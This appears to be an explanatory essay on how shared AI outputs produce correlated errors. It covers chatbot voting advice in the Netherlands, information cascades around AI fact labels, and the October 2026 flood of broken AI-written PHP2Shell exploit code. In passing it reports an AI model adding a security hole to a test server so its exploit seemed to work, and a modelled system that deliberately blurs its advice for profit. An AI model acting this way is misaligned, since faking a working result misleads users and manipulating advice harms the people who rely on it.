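The research programme AlgoSoc estimates that one in ten people overall were likely to ask a chatbot for voting advice. This figure measures intentions, and some people who planned to ask probably never did, while others may have asked on impulse. Young people were about three times as likely as the oldest group to plan on asking, so bad advice could have hurt parties with many young supporters the most.

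The interior minister later told parliament that a growing number of voters had used chatbots as voting aids before the October election, but gave no figure (Ministerie van BZK, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). The official survey after the municipal elections of March 2026 doesn't show how many voters used chatbots either (Carmiggelt and van de Koppel, *Ervaringen van kiesgerechtigden bij de Gemeenteraadsverkiezingen 2026*, 2026). It found that 44 percent of voters who had looked for information used a voting aid, but chatbots were not among the four sources of information it asked about.

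The authority measured only the chatbots' advice, so no one knows how many people changed their vote because of it. The two parties the chatbots favoured both lost seats, with the PVV falling from 37 to 26 and GroenLinks-PvdA from 25 to 20. The CDA, which the chatbots almost never put first, rose from 5 to 18, and the centrist party D66, which they seldom put first, won the most votes. Other influences on voters were clearly stronger than any push from the chatbots, but the two favoured parties might have lost slightly more without it, so the election result doesn't reveal the effect. To measure it, researchers would have to assign some voters at random to consult a chatbot and then compare how the groups voted.

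### Company responses and the municipal elections of 2026

The authority called on the companies to stop people from using their chatbots for voting advice. Van der Burgt pointed out that chatbots already refuse some requests, such as for help with improvised weapons, and wanted them to refuse requests for voting advice too. By March 4, 2026, the interior ministry had talked with Anthropic and OpenAI. The minister's letter mentions continued contact about reliable election information, but no commitment by either company to refuse requests for voting advice. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, notes that the authority did not consider the bias deliberate.

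The authority also thinks that AI systems giving voting advice should meet the European Union's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover accuracy and consistency. The minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the EU's AI Act treats systems used to influence how people vote as high-risk. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 or later.

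The authority ran a second test for the municipal elections of March 18, 2026. Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by a company that sells encrypted e-mail, reports that the test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot. Fewer than 1 percent of their recommendations named a specific local party, although parties that exist in only one municipality often win a large share of the vote. Beeble attributes this to the small amount of text about such parties in the models' training data. If so, it is a purer case of correlated error than the national one, because the chatbots would be steering voters toward national parties in every municipality. However, Beeble's account is second-hand, and its ratings of the individual chatbots have no clear basis.

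Tools made specifically for elections also had problems. Local media reported that AI-generated voting aids had listed nonexistent parties and asked about matters outside a council's control, according to the interior ministry memo *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026). Most of the reports concerned keus.nl, which used Anthropic's Claude. Its maker took it offline, calling it an interesting experiment with too many flaws. The minister told parliament that such tools remain unreliable even with very strict instructions, but the ministry has no power to ban or regulate them.

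Some developers give the chatbot a smaller task. For Germany's election in February 2025, Michel Schimpf and colleagues built Wahl.Chat, which answers questions about parties from sources such as their manifestos and tells users when it can't find a party's position. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped develop a Dutch chatbot that explains the statements and difficult terms voters come across, using answers written by researchers. A mistake in one of those answers would still reach everyone who asked for that explanation. But voters would weigh the issues themselves, so a shared explanation wouldn't necessarily lead them to the same party.

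### A shared lean toward existing policy

Chatbots may also influence elections through their advice on individual policies. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo, which tested whether chatbots judge a policy differently when it already exists. In one scenario, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1 percent. The chatbot advises against introducing the pause, but when the staffer asks whether to repeal an existing pause with the same effect on emissions, it advises keeping it.

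The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 percent and described each policy once as new and once as existing, which made 4,800 prompts. Six chatbots answered all of them, giving 28,800 replies. A separate AI model classified the replies, and one researcher checked a sample by hand. On average, the chatbots supported a policy about 70 percent of the time when it already existed and about 34 percent when it was new.

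The study also reports that the odds of support were 7.5 times higher for existing policies. The odds ratio calculated from the two averages is only about 4.5. The larger number probably comes from a statistical model that compares the two descriptions within similar scenarios, which tends to give a higher ratio. The difference between 34 and 70 percent is easier to interpret.

Only 6.2 percent of the variation in the replies depended on which chatbot gave them, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. Someone who checked one chatbot's advice against another's would therefore often find the same lean. In a referendum on changing a law, a lean toward the status quo could favour the existing law in millions of separate conversations, because every voter would be asking about the same law. In a neighbouring country with the opposite law, the same chatbots could favour the opposite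 side.

A gap this large is hard to justify when the stated trade-off is identical, although some caution about change is reasonable because repealing a policy can have drawbacks that introducing it does not. The scenarios were artificial, and the researchers found no strong sign of the lean when they asked for recipes or advice on home heating.

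## An AI label that every reader sees: how a crowd stops correcting it

On a social network, readers often see an AI system's verdict on a post together with the reactions of earlier readers, whereas a voter who asks a chatbot for advice rarely sees what other people did with the same reply. Grok's fact-checks on X work this way, as do the labels that some platforms attach to news stories to show whether an AI model rated them true. The theory of information cascades explains how readers can fail to correct a wrong label even when every one of them reasons well.

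### How a cascade starts

Banerjee (1992), in *A simple model of herd behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently showed that sensible people can make the same mistake by copying one another. In the second paper's simplest model, people choose in turn between two options, and no one is rewarded for conforming. Each person has a private signal and sees what everyone before her chose, but not the signals behind those choices.

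Suppose readers judge one after another whether a news story is true. Each reader's own impression is right 70 percent of the time, and half of all stories are true. This one is false, but Anna, the first reader, has the wrong impression and posts "true". Bruno makes the same mistake and also posts "true".

Chloe, the third reader, thinks the story is false. She can tell that Anna's impression was "true". Bruno's probably was too, but if he disagreed with Anna, he had one impression on each side and may have tossed a coin. Chloe therefore puts the chance that the story is true at 57 percent and posts "true", against her own impression. David, the fourth reader, knows that Chloe would have posted "true" whatever she thought, so he learns nothing from her verdict. That leaves him in the same position as Chloe, so he also posts "true" whatever he thinks, as does everyone after him. If ten thousand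 people read the story, about seven thousand will think it is false, and all of them will post "true".

If Anna and Bruno had posted different verdicts, Chloe would have been back where Anna started. But cascades usually begin early. With impressions that are 70 percent accurate, the chance that one has begun after two readers is 79 percent, and after ten it is over 99.9 percent. When q is the accuracy of each reader's impression, the chance that the crowd settles on the right answer is:

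Chance of a correct cascade = q(1 + q) / (2(1 − q(1 − q)))

If each reader alone is right 70 percent of the time (q = 0.7), the crowd is right 75 percent of the time, only five points better, however many people take part. If 101 readers wrote down their impressions without seeing anyone else's, their majority would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also found that a better-informed first person can leave the rest worse off. If she is slightly more accurate than the others, the second person always defers to her, as does everyone after, and the whole group acts on one person's signal. If she is slightly less accurate, the second person acts on her own signal, which gives everyone from the third onward more evidence. Public information released before anyone has decided can do similar harm. The paper suggests, for example, that early reports about the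 health benefits of oat bran may have done more harm than good by starting a fad.

### How much people follow earlier choices

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the theory with two urns. Each participant saw a private draw from one of the urns, then publicly guessed in turn which urn it came from, earning money for a correct guess. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses gave later participants good reason to follow them.

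That doesn't prove that people worked out the odds. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether they do and found little sign of it. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better than rational calculation did. People who follow their own signals too often make some avoidable mistakes, but they give everyone after them more information.

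In a larger online experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so any difference between the worlds' download counts had to come from chance and people's influence on one another.

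In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than among people who chose independently. The hits also differed from world to world. The best songs, judged by the independent choices, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Both the concentration and the differences between worlds were greater in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. Part of that increase may have come from the layout, since people tend to look first at the top of a list.

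In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers inverted the popularity ranking and showed the false figures to some of 12,207 new participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted, so people's own tastes still had some influence.

Most ratings of online comments, like taste in music, have no right answer. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied these ratings in *Social influence bias*. They randomly changed the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on a news site similar to Reddit, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. In the results quoted by The Living Library's *Social influence bias*, an artificially positive rating made further positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25 percent on average. Other users corrected artificially negative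 ratings.

The increase came partly from changed opinions and partly from more people voting on a site where most votes were already positive, so the figures overstate how many people changed their minds. If readers treat AI labels as they treat positive and negative ratings, they will correct a label that wrongly condemns a story more readily than one that wrongly endorses it. However, none of these experiments included an AI label.

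### One label for every reader

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a label to the cascade model. An AI model judges the story once, and every reader sees the same verdict, which is right with probability A. Each reader also has her own impression, which is right with probability q, and sees all the earlier readers' verdicts. Readers know A and q.

To combine the evidence, it helps to work with odds. If a story is as likely to be true as false, a "true" label with accuracy A makes the odds that it is true A to 1 − A. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds, so the logarithms of the odds can simply be added:

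Log-odds that the story is true = ± log(A/(1 − A)) ± log(q/(1 − q)) + evidence from earlier verdicts

The first term is positive if the label is "true" and negative if it is "false". The sign of the second term depends in the same way on the reader's own impression.

The first reader has no earlier verdicts to consider. If the label contradicts her impression, she goes with whichever of the first two terms is larger, which is the label when A is greater than q. (If A equals q, the evidence is balanced, and Lu and colleagues assume that she follows the label.) So when the label is at least as accurate as she is, she posts its verdict whatever she thinks of the story, and her post reveals nothing about her impression. The second reader therefore faces the same choice and does the same, as does everyone after, so the crowd is right exactly as often as the label.

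If A is less than q, the first reader posts her own impression. Suppose the label is right. With probability q she agrees with it, and the label and her verdict together outweigh any single impression, so a cascade begins in the label's favour. With probability 1 − q she disagrees, and the public evidence then leans slightly against the label, because her impression is worth more than the label is. The second reader also posts her own impression. If she sides with the label, her verdict cancels the first reader's, and the third reader starts afresh with only the label to go on. If she sides against it, a cascade begins against the label. The chance R that the crowd ends up right therefore satisfies:

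R = q + (1 − q)qR, so R = q / (1 − q(1 − q))

If the label is wrong, a single reader who agrees with it at the start is enough to lock in the mistake, whereas overturning it takes two dissenters in a row. The chance W that the crowd overturns it is:

W = q(q + (1 − q)W), so W = q² / (1 − q(1 − q))

The label is right with probability A, so the crowd's overall chance of being right is:

Chance that the crowd is right = (Aq + (1 − A)q²) / (1 − q(1 − q)) if A is below q, and A otherwise

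With q = 0.7 and A below 0.7, the crowd keeps a correct label 89 percent of the time and overturns a wrong one 62 percent of the time. Once A reaches 0.7, the crowd keeps every label, correct or wrong.

### Why a slightly better label can hurt

The middle column of the table shows how often the crowd is right when q is 0.7 and readers know the label's accuracy. The last column shows how often the crowd would be right if readers gave the label some weight but believed it was less accurate than their own impressions.

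| Label's accuracy | Crowd right, if readers know the label's accuracy | Crowd right, if readers think the label is weaker than their own impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 77% | 77% |
| 60% | 78% | 78% |
| 69% | 80% | 80% |
| 71% | 71% | 81% |
| 80% | 80% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% |

Raising the label's accuracy from 69 to 71 percent lowers the crowd's from 80 to 71 percent, even though every reader reasons correctly. The first reader gains one percentage point of accuracy by following the label instead of her own impression, but later readers then learn nothing from her verdict and lose about nine points. The label must be right more than about 84.5 percent of the time, much more often than the readers are, before the crowd does better by following it outright than by treating it as weak evidence.

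That figure assumes that spreading a label's mistake and overturning a correct label are equally bad. If spreading a mistake does five times as much damage, the label must be right more than 96 percent of the time before the crowd should simply follow it.

A label can do harm even if it is more accurate than any reader. By Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula, the crowd would be right 75 percent of the time without a label, so a label that is right 71 percent of the time makes it less accurate. This assumes that readers toss a coin when their evidence is balanced. If they side with the earlier verdicts instead, everyone copies the first reader, and the crowd without a label is right only 70 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues write that the choice between these two rules doesn't affect which verdict the crowd settles on, but it does in this example.

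In Morris and Shin's model, by contrast, a public signal at least as precise as the private ones was always better than none. People in that model could not see each other's choices, but here the harm arises because readers learn from each other's verdicts.

Readers decide whether to use their own impressions based on how accurate they believe the label is, but how often it misleads them depends on its actual accuracy. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, the crowd was right about 77 percent of the time when readers knew the label was right only 55 percent of the time. When readers believed the same label was more accurate than they were, the crowd's accuracy fell to 55 percent. Distrusting an accurate label does less damage, because readers still learn from one another.

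The threshold also depends on what share of the stories they see readers expect to be true. If they know that about 62 percent are true, a "true" label needs to be only about 59 percent accurate to start an immediate cascade, while a "false" label needs to be about 79 percent accurate.

A platform might try to protect readers' independence by adding the label only after some of them have posted. In the simulations, this didn't help much, because everyone who posted after a label that was right 85 percent of the time followed it. If the label appeared more than halfway through the sequence, the overall count of verdicts could still favour the opposite answer and so fail to show what recent readers were saying.

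### How readers weighed a label in an experiment

Lu and colleagues compared the model with data from an earlier experiment in which 538 people judged news stories, about ten each. The experiment had 480 "rooms", and in each room 11 people judged the same story in turn. In a third of the rooms, nobody saw an AI label. In another third, people saw the label before forming an impression. In the rest, they recorded an impression first and then saw the label together with the earlier verdicts. The label was right for 75 percent of the 40 stories, while people's own impressions were right only about 51.5 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

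With such weak impressions, perfectly rational readers would have treated the label as as much evidence as about 18 such impressions and followed it every time. But at each position in the sequence, only between 56 and 71 percent of the participants' verdicts matched the label. All 11 verdicts matched it in 4 percent of the rooms where people saw it first and 12 percent of those where they saw it later.

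| How often the majority was right | No label | Label shown first | Label shown after own impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories where the label was right | about 54% | 71% | 71% |
| Stories where the label was wrong | about 54% | 33% | 38% |
| All stories | about 54% | 61% | 63% |

The label moved the crowd toward both right and wrong answers. It helped overall because it was right three times out of four. But the majority was still right less often than the label, so people in this experiment would have done better to follow it every time. The majority also failed to correct most of the wrong labels, although readers were free to reject them.

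The researchers then estimated how much weight people gave each kind of evidence. When people saw the label after forming an impression, they gave it about half the weight of that impression (0.49, 95 percent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67), or as much as about three and a half earlier readers' verdicts. When they saw the label first, they gave it as much weight as about six verdicts. Showing the label first therefore seems to anchor people more strongly.

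These weights also give a rough estimate of when the average reader abandons her own impression. Without a label, the earlier readers who disagree with her must outnumber those who agree by about nine. A label that contradicts her impression isn't enough on its own to change her mind, but it lowers the required margin to about four.

Participants varied widely around the average. About 46 percent gave their own impression much more weight than the label. About 20 percent belonged to a group that gave the label 1.8 times as much weight as their own impression, which in the model is enough to start a cascade at the first reader. The remaining 34 percent didn't fit clearly into either group. In the rooms without a label, the analysis found no group that would abandon its own impression because of one earlier verdict.

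Some results don't fit the model. Agreement with the label ranged from 12 percent for one story to 100 percent for another, and about a third of the rooms settled on the verdict opposite to the label's, whether the label was right or wrong. Some stories probably looked true, or false, to almost everybody, so readers' impressions were not independent. A crowd that shares a mistaken impression can't correct a label that agrees with it. The experiment also used one set of stories and one group of participants, many of whom were in several rooms together.

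### Giving readers different labels

Lu and colleagues propose replacing the single label with a separate AI judgment for each reader, with errors independent of the others'. A reader who trusts her label too much will still post its verdict, but the next reader sees a different label, so the posted verdicts add up to independent evidence. Under this design, greater trust in the labels makes the crowd more accurate.

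They tested this in simulations with 60 readers whose own impressions were right 70 percent of the time. In one set, 60 percent of the readers gave the AI too little weight and 40 percent gave it too much. This crowd was more trusting than the one in the experiment, in which only about 20 percent clearly preferred the label to their own impression. When the AI was right 85 percent of the time, giving readers separate labels instead of a shared one raised the crowd's accuracy from 85 to 99 percent. When the AI was right 60 percent of the time, the crowd's accuracy rose from 77 to 88 percent.

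These gains require the labels' errors to be independent, which is hard to arrange even with models from different companies. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 60 labels would be worth only about two independent ones.

With separate labels, the platform would also show readers conflicting labels on the same story. A shared label that is right 85 percent of the time is wrong for every reader on 15 percent of stories, whereas separate labels of the same quality are wrong for about 15 percent of readers on every story. Two friends who notice that their labels differ might conclude that neither is worth much, and the simulations don't include this loss of trust.

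Another proposal is to call in an expert when the crowd takes a long time to settle. If readers treat the label as weaker than their own impressions, a wrong label draws more disagreement than a correct one. With q at 0.7, an average of 2.2 readers post their own impressions before a cascade begins if the label is wrong, compared with 1.6 if it is right. A slow start is therefore weak evidence that the label is wrong. The simulations assumed that the expert is always right.

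Expert review works worst when readers trust the label most, which is also when the label's mistakes spread furthest. When readers gave the label little weight, expert review let the crowd keep nearly all correct labels and overturn about 70 percent of wrong ones. It helped the mixed crowd much less, because readers who trusted the label started cascades immediately and left no sign of doubt. With the better AI, only 13 percent of rooms needed the expert by this test, and the share of wrong labels that the crowd overturned rose only from 19 to 31 percent.

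Giving people different information has its own risk if the company providing it wants a particular outcome. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models an AI system that sends each person a separate recommendation about, say, a new restaurant. The system doesn't know whether the restaurant is good and cannot lie, but it can make each recommendation more or less accurate. Each person also sees whether the people before them went.

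Suppose those customers lead everyone to think there is a 65 percent chance that the restaurant is good. A recommendation that is right 70 percent of the time can still keep people away, because a negative one lowers that chance to 44 percent. If the recommendation is right only 60 percent of the time, a negative one lowers it to 55 percent, and people go anyway. A system that earns money from the restaurant therefore does better by making its advice vaguer. Arghal and colleagues proved that such a system sometimes does this deliberately. They also showed that the system can make people much better or worse off even when it has no more information than they do and they know how accurate its advice is.

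### Stubborn readers, written reasons and later evidence

In the cascade model, readers are fully rational and post only yes-or-no verdicts, and no new evidence arrives later. Each of these assumptions makes it harder for the crowd to recover from a mistake.

Real readers often trust their own impressions more than they should according to the model, and this can help the crowd correct itself. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how this might happen when the better of two options is less popular. Many people choose the popular option, but a substantial number choose the better one anyway. Their choices give others a reason to do the same, and the better option may eventually take the lead. A few well-informed readers can have a similar effect. If a label is right 71 percent of the time, a reader whose own impression is right 75 percent of the time will post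 her own verdict, which gives other readers new information.

Yes-or-no verdicts hide how close a decision was. Suppose that Anna, Bruno and Chloe had instead posted the probability that the story was true. Anna would have posted 70 percent and Bruno 84. Chloe, whose own impression was that the story was false, would have posted 70, but she would have posted 93 if her impression had been that it was true. David could then have worked out her impression from her number, and the crowd would have kept learning. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Lee that, when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, they generally converge on the right one.

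Readers can also give reasons in comments, and a comment such as "The photograph is from 2019" gives later readers evidence they can check, unlike a vote of "false". The cascade model therefore fits vote buttons better than comment sections, although many people read only the vote totals.

Showing a confidence score on the label would also make the drop from 80 to 71 percent in the table less abrupt. Lu and colleagues found that when the label is a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, only strong scores start a cascade at the first reader. When the score is weak, readers' own impressions can still affect their judgments. The chance of an immediate cascade then rises gradually as the label improves.

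New evidence can easily break a cascade, because a cascade rests on very few people's information. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that a public signal weaker than one person's private signal can be enough, even after millions have copied one another. They modeled 1,000 people whose private signals were each right 75 percent of the time. The group ended in the correct cascade 81 percent of the time without public signals, 86 percent with an average of one along the way, and 98 percent with an average of ten.

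They give a possible real case from a village in New Mexico, where 84 farmers grew corn. A new hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of farmers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3 percent because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse.

Real crowds may be harder to correct than this theory predicts. A rational reader ignores verdicts that merely repeat the label, but participants in the labelling experiment gave weight to the running total of verdicts. Each repetition therefore made the majority look stronger, and a correction then has to outweigh the whole total.

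Even among rational readers, a more accurate label is harder to correct when it is wrong. If readers' own impressions are right 70 percent of the time and the label is right 71 percent of the time, a public correction that is right only 52 percent of the time is enough to make them post their own impressions again. If the label is right 90 percent of the time, the correction must be right more than 79 percent of the time to have the same effect.

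## What agreement is worth when everyone asked the same source

Everyone who saw a label in the labelling experiment knew it came from an AI system. But people who repeat a chatbot's answer often don't mention where they got it, so a reader can mistake many copies of one answer for many separate findings. Something like this seems to have happened in October 2026, when thousands of pages appeared online claiming to demonstrate the same two software flaws.

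### Thousands of demonstrations, one odd mistake

The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, were in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. At worst, they let an attacker take control of a server. According to Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026), the security company Wiz found them together with Calif and OpenAI, and the PHP team released fixes on October 21. People rushed to publish "proofs of concept", which are programs meant to show that an attack works, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

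Ten hours after the news broke, Taylor (2026) wrote in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* that there were thousands of these programs and that none worked on a standard PHP installation. Most shared the same strange defect. They worked only if the server already had a different and serious security hole, so breaking in showed very little about PHP. In some cases, the AI model that wrote the program had itself added the hole to the test server.

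It would be surprising if so many people had made this mistake independently. Taylor thinks they asked Claude or a similar model to write the program, and the model made the same bad decision for all of them. He calls these choices "Decision Schelling Points". The comparison with Schelling is loose, because nobody gained anything by publishing the same program as everyone else. The pattern is closer to what Ballestero and colleagues call primary monoculture.

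Taylor links to three repositories but doesn't say how many he tested or how he chose them. Analysts at Recorded Future, writing the same day, said only that the programs' effectiveness varied. They also reported that one security researcher published two programs and later found that the theory behind them was wrong, but some other repositories still described it. People who copy one another's code can spread the same mistake across a site even if none of them asks a chatbot.

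Counting repositories is also a poor guide because some contain no attack code, only AI-written descriptions and placeholders. This is the most common reason that VulnCheck, a security company that reviews such repositories, rejects them. More than a year earlier, h0wdy and hrbrmstr (2025) had complained in *The PoC Pollution Problem* that broken AI-generated programs were wasting the time of people who write software to detect attacks.

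The flaws were real. The security company Wiz had demonstrated attacks on common types of website, and another, watchTowr, had reproduced one of the flaws before the fixes came out. Pavur then tested how hard an attack was in practice (*Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*, 2026). He put the key to a wallet holding $500 of bitcoin on a rented server and invited anyone to steal it. Tens of thousands of people tried, many presumably with AI help, and one succeeded with an attack tailored to that server.

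PHP did have a serious flaw, but the repositories were poor evidence for it, and many gave the false impression that anyone could exploit it. watchTowr's one successful reproduction was better evidence of the flaw than thousands of programs that failed.

### What ten repetitions are worth

Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, repeating what a source said does not make it more likely to be true. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source is right about such claims 90 percent of the time. If the source says the claim is true, the odds that it is true are 9 to 1. If ten such sources independently say so, each multiplies the odds by 9, which brings them to 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If ten people repeat what one source told them, the odds are still 9 to 1.

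Most real cases lie between these extremes, because some people check an answer before they pass it on. Suppose each of the ten would independently catch and drop a false answer with probability 0.2, and none would drop a true one. A false answer then gets past all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If all ten pass on the answer, the odds that it is true rise from 9 to 1 to about 84 to 1.

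Some people also drop answers that are true. Let t be the chance that a person repeats the answer if it is true, and f the chance that she repeats it if it is false. Then:

Odds after n people repeat the answer = 9 × (t/f)ⁿ to 1

| Chance of repeating a true answer (t) | Chance of repeating a false answer (f) | Odds after ten repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 9 to 1 |
| 80% | 80% | 9 to 1 |
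| 90% | 80% | 29 to 1 |
| 100% | 80% | 84 to 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 9,216 to 1 |

In the second row, people hold back a fifth of all answers, but they are as likely to doubt a true answer as a false one, so their agreement adds no evidence. Scepticism helps only if people hold back false answers more often than true ones.

The checks must also be independent. If all ten people check the answer against the same web page, and that page has a 0.2 probability of exposing a false answer, they have made only one check. The odds that the answer is correct are then about 11 to 1 instead of 84 to 1. People who ask a second chatbot run a similar risk if the two companies' models make the same mistakes.

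Consulting a separate source adds much more evidence than light checking does. If eight of the ten people repeat one source and the other two each consult an equally good independent source, their agreement amounts to three independent reports, and the odds that their answer is right are 729 to 1.

The figure of 84 to 1 also assumes that ten people asked and all ten repeated the answer. On GitHub, a reader sees only the programs that people chose to publish. If 10,000 people had asked for a program and a fifth of them had noticed that it failed and not published it, 8,000 would still have appeared. A reader who doesn't know how many people asked can't tell that 2,000 are missing, so she learns almost nothing from the total.

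### Followers who check and followers who repeat

The philosopher Alvin Goldman reached a similar conclusion in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and whether she should count how many others are on each side. His main example was a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru has a thousand such followers, their agreement gives the novice no more reason to believe him than his own word does. Goldman made the same point about rumours, which don't become more credible when a second and third person pass them on uncritically.

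Goldman called such a follower a non-discriminating reflector. Given that the guru believes a claim, the follower is as likely to believe it if it is false as if it is true, so t equals f in the formula above. Goldman held that a follower's agreement adds some weight even if she isn't completely independent of the guru, as long as she would be less likely to go along with him when he was wrong.

David Coady replied in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that people may have good reasons for choosing the expert they follow. A patient who accepts everything her doctor says about a drug can't judge the drug herself, but she may have chosen the doctor carefully. If many patients have chosen the same doctor carefully, their trust is evidence that the doctor is reliable.

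Followers' careful choice of a source can matter a lot when its quality is in doubt, but only up to a limit. Suppose a novice thinks a source is equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or useless (right half the time). When it endorses a claim, the odds that the claim is true are 7 to 3. If its followers' careful choice convinces her that the source is good, the odds rise to 9 to 1. More followers can't raise them further, because even a good source is wrong one time in ten.

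Coady's argument gives a reason to take a popular chatbot more seriously than an unknown website. But people also choose a chatbot because it is free, familiar or already on their phone. Even those who choose it for its accuracy mostly judge it on everyday questions, which are a poor test of how well it can demonstrate a new flaw in PHP.

Jennifer Lackey challenged Goldman in a different way in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013). She argued that people who get a belief entirely from someone else can still be responsible for it if they judge how reliable that person is, watch for contrary evidence and are ready to change their minds. If many people who depend on one source do this, their agreement can be stronger evidence than one person's belief.

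Goldman's definition allows for such people, since a follower who watches for contrary evidence is more likely to drop a false claim than a true one. The disagreement is therefore partly about how common mere repeaters are. Among chatbot users, that probably depends on how easy an answer is to check and how much they lose if it is wrong. Someone who cooks from a chatbot's recipe finds out whether it works when they eat the food. Checking a PHP program took more effort but was still possible, and Taylor urged his readers to set up an ordinary server and run the program themselves instead of asking a model to run it. A person who publishes a historical claim or a medical explanation may never get such a clear test.

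### Counting the same evidence twice

People often fail to correct for a shared source even when they have the information to do so. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants estimated an unknown number and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers each produced an estimate that was imprecise but right on average. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw computer A's estimate and three reports, each of which averaged A's estimate with one other computer's. Participants knew how the reports were made.

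An example with invented numbers shows the problem. If the four computers estimate 100, 60, 70 and 50, the best guess is their average, 70. Participants in the second group would see computer A's estimate of 100 and its average with each of the others, which are 80, 85 and 75. Someone who averages these four numbers gets 85, because A's estimate is included in all of them. She gives A a weight of 62.5 percent and each of the others 12.5 percent, when each should get 25 percent. She could easily avoid this by working out the original estimates. If the average of 100 and another estimate is 80, the other estimate must be 60.

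Many participants in the second group gave answers close to the simple average of the reports they saw. The bias varied, with some participants correcting for the overlap almost completely and others hardly at all. When Enke and Zimmermann drew participants' attention to the separate estimates behind the reports, the bias shrank considerably. Most people could therefore do the arithmetic but didn't realize they needed to.

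People who read ten similar posts online rarely know which writers asked a chatbot or how much each one changed the reply, so even those alert to the problem can't separate the shared part from the rest. A warning that posts may have a common source would therefore help them less than it did in the laboratory.

Neglecting correlation has a different effect when people are trying to coordinate. *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities* (Giordano, 2026) describes people who know how often each piece of advice is given but not how one person's advice relates to another's. An example is a committee whose members read reports by consultants with shared sources. In the main version of the model, people assume as little as possible about how the pieces of advice are related, so they treat them as independent.

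In one of his examples, two divisions of a company want to adopt the same technical standard. Each gets a recommendation from its own consultant, and the two consultants use overlapping data. The two standards are equally good, and each consultant recommends each one half the time. Each division therefore thinks the other is equally likely to choose either standard, so it has no reason to depart from its own recommendation. But the consultants always recommend different standards, so the divisions never match. If each had tossed a coin instead, they would have matched half the time.

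If the recommendations were always identical, the divisions would always match, but each would still expect to match only half the time. People who share a chatbot could also underestimate how well they could coordinate by following its suggestion.

Hiding a correlation can even leave everyone better off. In another of Giordano's examples, two firms each decide whether to expand in a market with room for only one expansion. An analyst privately advises both to stay small every time, and discloses only that the two are never both advised to expand. Each firm thinks there is an even chance that the other has been told to expand, so it stays small. Both earn 5. If they knew exactly how the analyst gave advice, the best arrangement that would work would earn them an average of about 4.67. These results are theoretical, and the example of the two divisions depends on a particular rule for how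 people fill in what they don't know.

### Shared mistakes as evidence of a common source

A reader can sometimes tell from people's answers whether they share a source, and mistakes are the most useful clue. Suppose a person working alone and a shared source would each give a certain answer with probability p. Two people with independent sources both give that answer with probability p², while two people who repeat the shared source both give it with probability p. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds that they share a source by p/p², or 1/p.

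When two people give the same answer, their agreement multiplies the odds that they used a common source by 1/p, where p is the chance that someone working alone would give that answer. If the answer is correct and 90 percent of people working alone get it right, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.1. If it is a peculiar mistake that one person in a hundred would make, they rise by a factor of 100. Each additional person who gives the same answer multiplies the odds by 1/p again, so ten matching correct answers raise them by a factor of about 2.6, and three people making the same one-in-a-hundred mistake raise them by a factor of 10,000.

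Editors of ancient texts have long treated shared errors as evidence of a shared source. If two manuscripts contain the same nonsensical slip, both probably descend from one copy that contained it, whereas a correct word they share may have reached them by separate routes. Some mapmakers have added fictitious streets to their maps for the same reason. A rival could have found the real streets by surveying, but almost certainly copied any invented one.

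A shared mistake is weaker evidence of a common source if many people would make it on their own. A trick question can lead half a class to the same wrong answer without any copying. The defect that Taylor noticed is strange enough to make a common origin likely, but it doesn't show whether people asked the same model or copied an early repository. Finding the same defect in fresh replies from the model, in sessions without internet access, would be much better evidence for his explanation.

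### The tariff formula of April 2025

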